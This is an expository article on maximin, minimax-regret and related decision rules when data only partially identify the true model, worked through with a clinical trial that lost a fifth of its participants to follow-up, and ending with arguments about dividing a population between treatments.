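# Maximin and minimax-regret decisions when data leave several models possible, and when a confidence region guarantees the result

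## Decisions when the data are consistent with several models

Decision theory studies how to choose among actions when their results depend on facts the chooser does not know. More data would often supply those facts, but sometimes no amount of the available kind of data would, because two or more models of how outcomes arise fit everything anyone can observe and yet disagree about which action is best. For example, a health service may run a large trial of a new treatment and still not know whether it is better than the old one, because some patients left the trial and nobody recorded their outcomes. Econometricians call this situation *partial identification*, and since the 1990s they have learned a good deal about how to make decisions in it.

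Much of that work uses one of two rules. Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in a 1950 book, picks the action with the best worst-case expected result. Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage suggested a year later in a review of the book, picks the action that minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best available action. Both rules need a list of models that might be true, and in practice that list is estimated from a sample and is subject to sampling error. Econometricians have therefore also studied how likely it is that the chosen action's true expected result will be at least as good as the worst case on the estimated list.

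Economists often give advice of this kind. In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, Opocher (2026) found at least one policy recommendation in 321 of 471 empirical papers published in five American Economic Association journals from 2015 to 2025.

The study of what data can reveal and the study of how to choose without probabilities developed separately. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg used the word *ambiguity* for the situation of someone who can list the possible states of the world but has no probabilities for them. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, connected this idea with econometrics in *Identification problems and decisions under ambiguity* (2000). He argued that a decision maker faces ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense when the choice depends on a distribution that certain assumptions do not reveal even with unlimited observations. Manski dates the connection to this article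 and another from 2002, but his working paper *Treatment under Ambiguity* (1996) already treated ambiguity as the usual situation for anyone planning treatments for a population.

### Actions, models and the identified set

In this section, *a* is an action and θ is a *model*, a description of how outcomes arise that is detailed enough to determine the expected utility U(a, θ) of every action. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities under the model. For a planner who chooses on behalf of a population, it may be the share of people who recover. Research supplies the list of models but has no special authority over U, which represents what the planner wants.

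Henry and Onatski (2011), in *Set Coverage and Robust Policy*, give a compact account of where the list comes from. Each case has a visible part, x, which anyone can observe over repeated experiments, and a hidden part, ε, which nobody observes. A model gives a probability to every pair (x, ε). Adding up those probabilities over the hidden part yields the model's prediction for the visible part, and the *identified set* contains every model whose prediction is exactly right:

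Θ_I = { θ : Σ_ε P_θ(x, ε) = P(x) for every x }

Here P(x) is the true distribution of what can be observed. Two models in Θ_I may differ by any amount in the hidden part, and further observations of x will never distinguish them. The data identify the model if Θ_I has a single member, and only partially identify it if Θ_I has more than one. The planner may also use outside knowledge about how x and ε are related to remove some models from the set.

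Several models can remain possible for reasons other than missing records. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes climate science as such a case, in which several dozen groups run their own climate models and historical data have not allowed anyone to rank the models or identify the best.

The theory rests on the strong assumption that the true model is on the initial list, so it offers no protection against possibilities that nobody thought of. Dominitz and Manski (2025) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that too short a list makes some reasonable actions look clearly inferior, while too long a list keeps actions that available knowledge would have ruled out.

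### Two gaps in knowledge

A planner working from a sample faces two sources of uncertainty. The first is *sampling error*, the chance difference between the averages in a finite sample and those in the population, which shrinks as the sample grows. The second would remain even with unlimited data. Tjalling Koopmans separated the two in 1949 with a thought experiment, which Manski quotes at length. Koopmans imagined knowing the probability distribution of the observations exactly, which no finite sample allows, and asked what would still be impossible to determine. Whatever remains undetermined is a problem of identification, and only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data will reduce it.

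A numerical example shows the difference. In a trial, 1,000 people receive a new treatment. It succeeds for 520 and fails for 280, and the researchers lose touch with the other 200 before recording their results. The planner knows from long experience that the existing treatment, the status quo, succeeds 60% of the time. Utility is the share of the population for whom treatment succeeds. To set sampling error aside for now, suppose that the trial's shares exactly match those of the population the planner will treat.

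Let q be the unknown success rate among the people whom the trial lost. Of the 800 it followed, 520 succeeded, a rate of 0.65. The success rate in the whole population is then an average of the two groups, weighted by their sizes:

success rate = 0.65 × 0.80 + q × 0.20 = 0.52 + 0.20q

The records give no information about q, which could be anything from 0 (all 200 failed) to 1 (all 200 succeeded). The success rate of the new treatment therefore lies between 0.52 and 0.72. These bounds are *sharp*, meaning that every value between them corresponds to a possible q, so no narrower interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate. Manski first derived them in 1989. Dominitz and Manski show that the same argument applies to any outcome measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the width of the interval always equals the share of missing outcomes.

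In the notation above, the visible part x is the trial's record (success, failure or lost), the hidden part is the result for a person whom the trial lost, and a model in the identified set comes down to a single number, q. Subtracting the status quo's 0.60 gives the effect of switching to the new treatment:

effect = −0.08 + 0.20q

It runs from −0.08 to +0.12 and is zero at q = 0.40, when 80 of the 200 lost people succeeded and the two treatments are equally good. The new treatment is better if more than 80 succeeded and worse if fewer did.

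If the trial were a hundred times larger and lost people at the same rate, it would record 52,000 successes and 28,000 failures and lose 20,000 people. The success rate would again lie between 0.52 and 0.72, and the effect between −0.08 and +0.12. The planner would now need to know whether more than 8,000 of the 20,000 succeeded, and would be no better able to tell than before. The extra 99,000 participants would only make the planner more certain of the bounds 0.52 and 0.72.

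### What would narrow the set

Better follow-up could settle the choice. If the success rate among people the trial follows stayed at 0.65, the lower bound would reach 0.60 once losses fell to about 7.7%. With fewer losses than that, the new treatment would be better under every model. Another source of data, such as administrative records for the people lost to follow-up, might also settle it.

Researchers more often remove the ambiguity with an assumption, usually that outcomes are *missing at random*, so that the people lost to the trial do as well on average as the people it followed. That sets q at 0.65, the success rate at 0.65 and the effect at +0.05. But the trial's data cannot test this assumption, because the test would require the missing outcomes. If people tend to leave a trial because the treatment is not helping them, q could easily be under 0.40, and the planner who switched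 because of the +0.05 would have made things worse.

The planner could make an intermediate assumption, that success rates among the lost and the followed differ by at most 20 percentage points. Then q lies between 0.45 and 0.85, the overall success rate lies between 0.61 and 0.69, and the new treatment is better. The break-even point is a maximum difference of 25 points, and at 30 either treatment could be better. A reader who disagrees with the conclusion can therefore see which assumption to dispute, which would not be possible if the report gave only the figure of +0.05. Manski calls the trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make the inference less believable.

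Combining groups can also narrow the range of possible values. In an example of Manski's, the records of three clinicians put the survival rate of their patients between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If we assume that the true rate is the same for all three, it must lie in all three intervals, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. The lower bound comes from the third interval and the upper bound from the second, so the first interval contributes nothing, although it is the narrowest.

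William Cochran, who with two colleagues had proposed a related worst-case analysis of survey nonresponse in 1954, later thought the resulting bounds too wide to be useful. Dominitz and Manski note that recent American election polls often have response rates below 2%. With 98% of the answers missing, bounds computed without assumptions about the missing answers are almost as wide as the whole scale. They consider such agnosticism excessive when researchers know something credible about who fails to respond, and I think they are right. When researchers know nothing about this, though, they can narrow the interval only by making an assumption.

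In the running example, the planner knows the success rate of the status quo. Manski (1999), in *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems*, studied the harder case in which both success rates are uncertain. The planner has only observed a population in which each person received one treatment or the other, for unknown reasons, so each person's outcome under the other treatment is missing. If half the population received each treatment, the bounds on each success rate are 0.5 wide, and the bounds on the difference between them are 1 wide. Because the difference must lie between −1 and +1, an interval of that width always includes zero. With no further assumptions, such data can never establish which treatment is better. In the running example, 620 recorded successes instead of 520 would have been enough to establish this, because the lower bound would have been 0.62,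 above the status quo's success rate.

### Dominance

A planner can rule out dominated actions without taking a position on q. An action is *dominated* if some other action does at least as well under every model in the set and strictly better under at least one. Decision theorists agree on very little in this area except that nobody should knowingly choose a dominated action. If the status quo had succeeded only 50% of the time, it would be dominated here, because the new treatment succeeds at least 52% of the time whatever q is.

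With a status quo of 0.60, neither treatment dominates. Dividing the population between them does not help either. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, take the action *a* to be the share of people who get the new treatment, with utility moving in a straight line between the two extremes. For the trial this gives

U(a, q) = 0.60 + a × (−0.08 + 0.20q)

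and the expected success rates come out as follows.

| Share given the new treatment | q = 0 | q = 0.40 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a = 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Half (a = 0.5) | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Everyone (a = 1) | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

For any two shares, the larger is better when q is above 0.40 and worse when q is below it. No share therefore dominates another, so the principle of rejecting dominated choices, which everyone accepts, eliminates none of them. Letting the action depend on the sample does not help. For estimates with normally distributed errors, Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that once the bounds on the effect lie on either side of zero over some open range of possible data distributions, every rule for turning data into actions is undominated, including rules that ignore the data.

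A Bayesian planner puts a probability distribution on q and, because utility is linear in q, switches to the new treatment if the mean of that distribution is above 0.40. This is coherent, but the decision then depends on the distribution the planner chose. In most statistical problems, a large sample gradually overrides the analyst's prior. Here, a larger trial with the same rate of losses gives no information about q, so the planner's distribution for q stays the same unless the prior links q to the recorded outcomes. Planners who have good grounds for such a distribution should use it. Maximin and minimax regret are for planners who do not, and the two rules can disagree.

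### When the set has to be estimated

So far we have used the trial's shares in place of the population's, which they only estimate. With 1,000 participants, the recorded success share of 0.52 has a standard error of √(0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000), or about 0.016. This is the typical size of its chance deviation from the true share. A second trial just like the first might well have recorded 505 successes, or 540. The bounds of 0.52 and 0.72 are therefore uncertain, and the planner does not know the identified set exactly.

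The standard tool for this is a *confidence region*, a set of models computed from the sample by a procedure that has a stated probability of containing the true model. In the simplest case, the region is an interval for a single number. For the share of the population that such a trial would record as successes, the usual 95% interval is 0.52 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 0.489 to 0.551. The 95% is the *level*, written 1 − α, where α, here 5%, is the failure rate the analyst accepts.

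The 95% confidence level describes the procedure before the data come in: if researchers ran the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. Any one interval, such as 0.489 to 0.551, either contains it or does not, and the analyst cannot tell which. Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, also state their guarantees over repeated draws of the data, for every model that might be true.

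In the trial of 100,000 people, the interval shrinks to about 0.517 to 0.523, but the gap of 0.20 from the missing outcomes does not change. A confidence region for the treatment's success rate must allow for both sampling error and the missing outcomes, so it must extend somewhat below 0.52 and somewhat above 0.72. How far it extends depends on whether it is meant to cover each model in the identified set separately or the whole set at once.

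Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals, seems to have had action in mind from the start. Andrews and Chen quote a passage in which he has the user of an interval assert, "or act on the assumption", that the true value lies inside it. But assuming that the truth lies somewhere in a region doesn't determine which action to take, and a probability of covering the true model is not a guarantee about the utility of the planner's action.

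This leaves two questions. First, which action should the planner choose when the set of possible models is known and no action dominates? Second, suppose the planner has only a region estimated from a sample and picks an action by treating that region as the full list of models. If the action's lowest expected utility on the region is v, under what conditions will its utility really be at least v, with probability 1 − α?

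## Maximin: choosing the action with the best worst case

When no action dominates, a planner who knows the identified set can still compare actions by how badly each could turn out. Under maximin, the planner works out the lowest expected utility that each action has on the set, its *worst-case value*, and takes the action for which this value is highest:

choose *a* to maximize min U(a, θ), where the minimum runs over all θ in Θ_I

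In the trial, the worst-case value is 0.52 for the new treatment, 0.56 for an even split of the population and 0.60 for the status quo, so a maximin planner keeps the status quo. If the status quo's worst-case value were 0.45, the planner would switch to the new treatment, because its worst-case value of 0.52 would be higher.

But with a status quo of 0.45, the new treatment would also be better under every model. Whenever the planner knows the result of one action exactly, the other action has a better worst case only if it is better under every model. In such a comparison, maximin goes beyond the principle of dominance only by staying with the known action when neither action dominates.

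When both actions have uncertain outcomes, maximin compares their worst cases. Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, imagines a slot machine with two arms. The first pays somewhere between 0.1 and 0.8, and the second between 0.3 and 0.5. The first arm's advantage over the second could be anything from −0.4 to +0.5, and most people who saw only that range would probably pull the first arm. A maximin player pulls the second, because it pays at least 0.3 while the first might pay only 0.1. A maximin planner choosing between two treatments therefore needs to know the worst case for each, which a report giving only the range of their difference leaves out. Cui found similarly shaped bounds when estimating the chances that young men in an American survey would earn more than the median wage with and without education beyond high school.

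### Computing the worst case

With finitely many models, a table is enough. Suppose that two models remain possible, and that treatments A and B have these expected success rates:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B for everyone | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Half A, half B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If everyone must get the same treatment, A is the maximin choice. A planner who can divide the population does better by giving some people B, because B does well under the model that is bad for A. If a share b gets B, the success rate is 0.80 − 0.40b under model 1 and 0.50 + 0.20b under model 2. The lower rate is highest when the two are equal, at b = 0.5.

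*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) shows that mixing cannot help if both actions can have their lowest utility under the same model. The worst-case value of a mixture is then a weighted average of the two worst-case values, which cannot exceed the larger of them. This applies to the trial because the new treatment and the status quo both have their lowest utility at q = 0, so each person who switches to the new treatment lowers the worst-case value. Manski also gives an example in which mixing helps. One action yields 1 under the first model and 0 under the second, and the other action does the reverse. Either action alone could yield 0, but an even mixture yields 0.5 under both models.

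A planner who cannot divide the population could toss a coin to choose between A and B. The worst-case value is still 0.60, but it is now an average over the two outcomes of the toss. After the toss, everybody gets A, with a worst-case value of 0.50, or everybody gets B, with a worst-case value of 0.40. Tossing a coin therefore improves the worst case only if the planner judges the decision before the toss.

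Often the set contains infinitely many models that satisfy a list of linear constraints. Finding the worst case is then a *linear programme*, which means minimizing or maximizing a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard software solves such problems even with many thousands of variables. The identified set has this form whenever its only requirement is that each model's probabilities add up to the observed ones. In the trial, let s be the share of the population who would be lost and succeed, and f the share who would be lost and fail. To find the new treatment's worst case, the planner minimizes 0.52 + s subject to

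s + f = 0.20, s ≥ 0, f ≥ 0

The solution is s = 0. Each extra assumption adds a constraint. For example, the 20-point limit on the difference between people lost to follow-up and those followed keeps s between 0.09 and 0.17. This raises the minimum to 0.61, so the planner switches actions. Removing models from the set can raise an action's worst-case value but never lower it.

To find the best mixture as well, the planner has to maximize a minimum, which at first sight is not a linear programme. The way round this is *duality*: every linear minimization that has a solution has a companion maximization with the same optimal value. Write u(a, x, ε) for the utility of action *a* for a person with visible part x and hidden part ε, and w_a for the share of people who get action *a*. The planner then solves

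maximize Σ_x P(x) y(x), subject to y(x) ≤ Σ_a w_a u(a, x, ε) for every x and ε

where the shares w_a are at least 0 and add up to 1. Each y(x) is the utility that the planner can count on for people with record x, whatever the hidden part turns out to be. For the new treatment it is 1 for recorded successes, 0 for recorded failures and 0 for the lost, and the total is again 0.52. The shares and the guaranteed utilities enter linearly, so a single linear programme finds the best mixture and its worst-case value together. Further constraints on the models add further variables.

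Analysts often replace a set of models with its *convex hull*, which adds every weighted average of those models. If utility is linear in the model, this does not change any action's worst-case value, because the utility under a weighted average of two models is the same weighted average of their utilities, which cannot be below the smaller one. For the same reason, a planner in the trial need only check q = 0 and q = 1.

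Expected utility is always linear in a model's probabilities, so the result holds when the analyst averages probabilities. It can fail when the analyst averages some other parameter. For example, if utility were (r − 0.5)² and r could only be 0 or 1, the worst case would be 0.25, but averaging would add r = 0.5, where utility is 0. The added models may also be hard to defend scientifically. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, point out that a hybrid of two models has less motivation than either. When expected utility is linear, adding hybrids doesn't change the maximin choice, because an action never does worse under a hybrid than under the worse of the two original models.

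### Wald's game against nature

Wald presented statistical decisions as a game in which the statistician chooses an action and Nature chooses the true model. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) describes how Wald took the idea from John von Neumann's theory of two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Wald measured results as losses, so he spoke of minimizing the maximum loss, which is the same as maximin if loss is utility with the sign reversed. Because the statistician does not know Nature's choice, Wald thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature wanted to do the most damage, though he did not think Nature was hostile.

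In the table of treatments A and B, the planner guarantees a success rate of 0.60 by giving each treatment to half the population. Suppose Nature picks model 1 with probability 1/3 and model 2 with probability 2/3. Then A and B both have an expected success rate of 0.60, and so does every mixture of them. So neither the planner nor Nature can gain by changing strategy. Statisticians call Nature's probabilities here the *least favorable prior*. A Bayesian who believed them would find the even split as good as any other. Wald proved that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax solution is optimal for some prior.

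This makes maximin seem more familiar to a Bayesian, but it also shows a weakness in using the game to justify the rule. The least favorable prior depends on the payoffs of the available actions. If a third treatment became available, the prior could change even though nobody had learned anything about which model is true. That would make sense if an opponent were responding to the planner's options, but nobody chose the outcomes of the people lost from a trial to work against the planner. Wald himself made only a modest claim for the rule, calling it "a reasonable solution" for cases in which no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it.

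### The Gilboa–Schmeidler axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) justify maximin differently, starting from a person's preferences. Their paper, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, begins with an experiment of Ellsberg's. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People win $100 if they correctly guess the color of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many do not care which color they bet on but prefer to bet on the urn with known proportions. No single probability explains this, because red and black would both need a probability below one half in the unknown urn. The preference can be explained by a set of probabilities if people judge each bet by its worst case. For example, if a person thinks the chance of black in the unknown urn could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, a bet on either color there counts as a 0.3 chance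 of winning, while a bet on either color in the known urn counts as a 0.5 chance.

Gilboa and Schmeidler then ask which preferences have this form. An *act* in their theory gives a lottery over prizes in each possible state of the world. A mixture of two acts gives, in every state, a chance of what one act would yield there and a chance of what the other would. They state six axioms, which in ordinary words are these:

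1. *Weak order.* The person can compare any two acts, and someone who likes f at least as much as g, and g at least as much as h, likes f at least as much as h.
2. *Certainty-independence.* If the person prefers f to g, the preference survives when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with an act that gives the same lottery in every state. The reverse also holds.
3. *Continuity.* If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse. No act is infinitely good or infinitely bad.
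4. *Monotonicity.* If f gives something at least as good as g in every state, f is at least as good as g.
5. *Uncertainty aversion.* If the person is indifferent between two acts, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
6. *Non-degeneracy.* The person is not indifferent among all acts.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved in a 1989 paper that a person satisfies the first five axioms if and only if there are a utility function and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions over states such that the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over C. The sixth axiom makes C unique.

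Certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion distinguish the theory from ordinary expected utility. The classical independence axiom requires preferences between two acts to stay the same when both are mixed with any third act, which leaves no room for hedging. Suppose a person is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn, and each bet is mixed half and half with the bet on red. The bet on red is unchanged, while the bet on black becomes a bet whose color depends on a coin toss, and it wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. Classical independence requires the person to remain indifferent, but someone who dislikes unknown odds will prefer the hedge. Certainty-independence permits this because it applies only to mixing with acts that give the same lottery in every state, and a bet on red does not.

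The theorem shows that people who accept all five axioms must express their caution as a minimum over a set of probabilities. The fifth axiom assumes an aversion to uncertainty, so the theorem does not establish that a rational person must be cautious.

The axioms also don't require C to match the identified set, because C comes from a person's choices and no axiom refers to data. Suppose three planners have seen the same trial, and take q to be the state. The first allows every distribution for q between 0 and 1, so C produces the same choice as maximin on the identified set. The second allows only distributions whose mean is between 0.45 and 0.85, and switches to the new treatment. The third is a Bayesian, with a single distribution in C. All three satisfy all six axioms. Gilboa and Schmeidler observe that their result supports Wald's criterion if we interpret C as the set of distributions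 that are possible in a statistical problem. But that interpretation adds the premise that the planner must guard against every model the data allow and no others.

One could also think this premise not cautious enough, because the true model may be missing from the list. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose a rule that also considers models outside the set, with a penalty that grows with their distance from it. The score of an action is the minimum, over all models p, of

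U(a, p) + λ × (distance from p to the set)

With an infinite λ the rule is ordinary maximin, and a smaller λ means the planner is more afraid that the whole list is wrong. If we set λ = 5 and measure distance by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, the new treatment's score in the trial falls from 0.52 to about 0.495. A planner who was certain that the status quo scores 0.50 would then keep the status quo under this rule, even though the new treatment is better under every model on the list. The planner has to choose λ without any guidance from the trial.

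### Savage's objection

In *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Manski quotes Savage's judgment, from a 1951 review, that the minimax rule is "ultra-pessimistic" and that "no serious justification for it has ever been suggested". This pessimism is easiest to see when the possible gain is large. Suppose the trial had recorded 590 successes and 50 failures and lost track of 360 people. The new treatment's success rate would then lie between 0.59 and 0.95. It would beat the status quo if more than 10 of the 360 lost people had succeeded, and 92% of the people the trial followed did succeed. A maximin planner would still keep the old treatment, giving up a possible gain of 35 percentage points to avoid a possible loss of one.

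Maximin judges each action only by its lowest utility across the possible models. A model in which every action does badly can therefore decide the choice, even if it hardly matters there which action the planner takes. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) contrasts maximin with minimax regret, which compares each result with the best achievable under the same model.

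Savage also objected that a maximin decision maker might disregard any amount of relevant evidence. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, regards this objection as the crux of Savage's criticism, and notes that Parmigiani argued in 1992 that minimax regret has the same flaw. A planner who already knows the identified set does respond to it, and would switch if the trial had recorded 620 successes. The problem arises earlier, when the planner decides whether to run a trial. Manski measures the maximin value of learning the distribution of the data by how much this knowledge raises the best worst-case value. The increase would be 0.02 with 620 successes, from 0.60 to 0.62, but is zero with 520. A planner who judges the trial by its least helpful result therefore expects no gain and should pay nothing for it. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of problems,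 a plan made before the data arrive is maximin-optimal if it keeps the status quo whatever the data turn out to be.

Defenders of maximin can reply that some people have a duty to protect the minimum and no right to risk it. A pension fund that has promised fixed payments breaks its promise if it falls short, and its members may gain nothing from a surplus. This is a good reason to consider worst cases, but it does not fully justify maximin. If the duty is to reach some threshold, the fund can choose on other grounds among all the actions whose worst case reaches it. A fund that followed maximin would keep giving up possible gains to raise a minimum that was already high enough.

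Irreversible harm is another common reason for caution. A planner who can withdraw a disappointing treatment next year risks less under the worst model than one whose mistake is permanent. The utility function should capture part of this difference, since a permanent harm should count for more than a temporary one under any decision rule. Beyond that, irreversibility supports maximin when the planner has no credible probabilities and any additional gain matters little compared with the harm.

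The trial doesn't obviously meet those conditions. If failure means death, people who die because the planner kept an inferior old treatment are harmed as irreversibly as those who die because of a bad new one. Maximin selects the old treatment because its known success rate of 0.60 is above the new treatment's worst case of 0.52, not because keeping it is harmless.

Savage saw a use for a worst-case rule in group decisions. According to Giocoli, he thought that an individual always has some probabilities to act on, but that the members of a group may disagree about them, and a minimax choice limits how much any member has to give up. Savage measured this sacrifice against the best available action, so his argument supports minimax regret more directly than maximin.

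### The Hurwicz compromise

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that a decision maker could give some weight to the best case as well. With a weight h between 0 and 1, the score of an action is

h × (its highest utility on the set) + (1 − h) × (its lowest utility on the set)

Maximin is the case h = 0. In the original trial, the new treatment scores 0.52 + 0.20h, so the planner switches if h is above 0.40. In the trial with 590 successes, the planner switches if h is above about 0.03. The rule avoids the most extreme results of maximin, but the planner must choose h.

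It also discards information about which model produces which result. In the table of treatments A and B, A scores 0.50 + 0.30h and B scores 0.40 + 0.30h, so a planner who must give everyone the same treatment prefers A whatever h is. But B is better under model 2, and a Bayesian who gave model 1 a probability below one third would choose B.

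## Minimax regret: limiting the loss against the best action for each model

A planner who uses minimax regret compares the actions under each model first and looks for a worst case afterwards, so the information that the Hurwicz score discards stays in use. The *regret* of an action under a model is the utility of the best action under that model minus the utility of the action taken:

R(a, θ) = max U(b, θ) − U(a, θ), where the maximum runs over all available actions *b*

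The planner chooses the action whose largest regret over the identified set is smallest. Manski uses maximum regret as shorthand for the furthest an action could fall short of the best action for the true model, so an action with a small maximum regret is close to the best whichever model in the set is true.

Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, points out that minimax regret protects against models in which the choice of action matters a lot, whereas maximin protects against models in which outcomes are very bad.

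### The share who get the new treatment

Suppose that the effect of switching to a new treatment could be anything from *l*, which is negative, to *u*, which is positive, and that a share *a* of the population gets it. If the effect is positive, everyone should have switched. The regret is the effect multiplied by the share who did not switch, so it is at most (1 − a)u. If the effect is negative, nobody should have switched, and the regret is at most a|l|. Treating more people lowers the first amount and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

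(1 − a)u = a|l|, which gives a = u / (u + |l|) = u / (u − l)

Substituting this share into either side gives a largest regret of |l|u / (u + |l|). In the trial, *l* is −0.08 and *u* is 0.12, so 60% of the population should get the new treatment, and the largest regret is 0.048.

| Share given the new treatment | Regret at q = 0 | Regret at q = 0.40 | Regret at q = 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
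| None | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 0.048 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Everyone | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

If everyone must get the same treatment, the minimax-regret planner switches to treating everyone, which has a maximum regret of 0.08, compared with 0.12 for treating no one. A maximin planner keeps the status quo whether or not the population can be divided.

In the trial with 590 successes, where maximin looked most pessimistic, the effect lies between −0.01 and +0.35, and a minimax-regret planner gives the new treatment to 97% of people. This share changes gradually with the planner's assumptions. In the original trial, if the planner assumes that success rates differ by at most 30 percentage points between people lost to follow-up and those followed, the effect lies between −0.01 and +0.11, and the share rises from 60% to 92%. If the limit is 25 points, the share reaches 100%. A maximin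 planner gives the new treatment to nobody until the limit falls to 25 points, and to everybody below that.

Minimax regret is less pessimistic than maximin, but extreme models still determine the answer, because the formula uses only *l* and *u* and ignores how plausible they are. If a planner adds one far-fetched model in which the new treatment is extremely effective, *u* rises and more people get the treatment.

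### When neither success rate is known

For two treatments A and B whose success rates are both uncertain, let M(A) be the most by which A could be better and M(B) the most by which B could be better. Manski shows that the share who get B should be

M(B) / [M(A) + M(B)]

In Cui's slot machine, the first arm might pay up to 0.5 more than the second or up to 0.4 less. A minimax-regret player with many pulls would use the first arm for 56% of them. With a single pull, this player would choose the first arm, because its largest possible regret is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the second. The maximin player chose the second arm. The minimax-regret player needs to know only the range of the difference in payoffs, so the report that left out what a maximin player needs would be enough here.

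Suppose each success rate can take any value in its own interval, whatever the other rate is, and a single treatment must be chosen. The largest regret from choosing A is B's upper bound minus A's lower bound, and the largest regret from choosing B is A's upper bound minus B's lower bound. Minimax regret therefore chooses the treatment whose interval has the higher midpoint. The midpoints are 0.45 and 0.40 for the slot machine, and in the trial they are 0.62 for the new treatment and 0.60 for the status quo. Maximin compares only the lower bounds, while the Hurwicz rule with a weight of one half makes the same choice as minimax regret.

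Manski worked out the case of missing outcomes under both treatments in a 2007 article, and Stoye restates the rule for a trial that can reach only a share *p* of the target population. The other people might respond in any way to either treatment. Let D be the amount by which the new treatment's success rate exceeds the old one's among the people the trial can reach. The effect in the whole population then lies between pD − (1 − p) and pD + (1 − p), and substituting these bounds for *l* and *u* gives

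share = 1/2 + pD / [2(1 − p)]

If the result is below 0, nobody gets the new treatment, and if it is above 1, everybody does. With p = 0.8 and D = 0.10, the share is 70% and the largest regret is 0.084. If the treatments do not differ among the people reached, the planner gives the new treatment to half the population. With the same p, the planner gives it to everyone if the difference is 0.25 or more, because the effect is then positive or zero under every model.

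When the trial reaches at most half the population, the formula always gives a share between 0 and 1, so replacing the true success rates with sample averages gives an unbiased estimate of the share, one that is correct on average over samples. According to *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021), Manski proved that any such unbiased estimate is a minimax-regret rule for finite samples.

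### Computing the largest regret

With many models, the planner can find an action's largest regret by comparing it with each alternative action in turn. If utility and the constraints on the models are linear, a linear programme finds the model under which the alternative has the greatest advantage. The largest of these advantages is the action's largest regret. As with maximin, adding weighted averages of the models to the set does not change the result, because the regret under a weighted average of two models cannot exceed the same weighted average of their regrets.

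Manski uses this method to choose drug doses when trials have tested only a few of them. He assumes that a higher dose never makes a patient's disease more likely and never makes a side effect less likely. These assumptions limit what could happen at the untested doses. A clinician choosing among T + 1 doses for one patient must solve T(T + 1) linear programmes. In cases with three and four doses, Manski found that the clinician sometimes chooses an untested dose.

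A health agency can also divide its patients among the doses, which makes the problem larger. Manski considers exact computation infeasible with more than three doses and searches a grid of possible allocations instead. But applying the duality step described for maximin once for each rival dose should avoid the need for a grid, because it turns the whole problem into a single linear programme.

### The case for dividing a population

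Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, compares dividing a population between treatments with spreading savings over several investments. His example is an imaginary disease, x-pox, which infects everybody and kills everyone left untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either the whole population survives or nobody does. Giving each treatment to half the population is certain to save half. A single patient cannot diversify this way, because each person must take one treatment or the other.

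Manski thinks there are reasonable arguments for either policy. The argument for dividing becomes stronger if the disease arrives in two waves, because the agency then learns from the first wave which treatment works and can save everyone in the second. He proposes an *adaptive* version of minimax regret, in which the planner recalculates the share for each new group using what is known by then.

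His numerical example is a school district where students complete an average of 2.7 grades in the four years after middle school. The district is considering a summer programme to prepare them for high school. At first the average with the programme could be anything from 0 to 4, so the district enrols (4 − 2.7) / 4, or 32.5%, of its students. A year later, 90% of those enrolled have completed a grade. The average with the programme must now be between 0.9 and 3.9, so the district enrols 40% of the next group. The share then rises to 50%, 70% and finally 100%, when the average turns out to be 3.1. The district gives each group the allocation that minimizes that group's largest regret, given what it knows at the time, so it never sacrifices one group to learn how to treat the next.

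This requires the planner to observe the outcomes. In the running example, the health service would learn from dividing next year's patients only if it followed them up. The original trial failed to follow up a fifth of its participants.

Minimax regret also differs from the common practice of keeping the old treatment until a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the new one is no better. That practice places the burden of proof on the new treatment. Manski sees no intrinsic reason to consider wrongly adopting it worse than wrongly rejecting it, and minimax regret measures both mistakes by the utility lost. A planner who does see such a reason, such as the expense of switching back, can include it in the utility function.

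### Objections to dividing

The main ethical objection to dividing people between treatments at random is that people who are alike in every way the planner can observe ought to get the same treatment. Manski replies that random division does treat them equally *ex ante*, before the draw, since everyone has the same chance of getting each treatment, though it treats them unequally *ex post*, after it. Democracies usually want equality *ex post* as well. For example, two Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same federal income tax. But democracies also accept random tax audits, random calls for jury service and, during the Vietnam War, a draft lottery.

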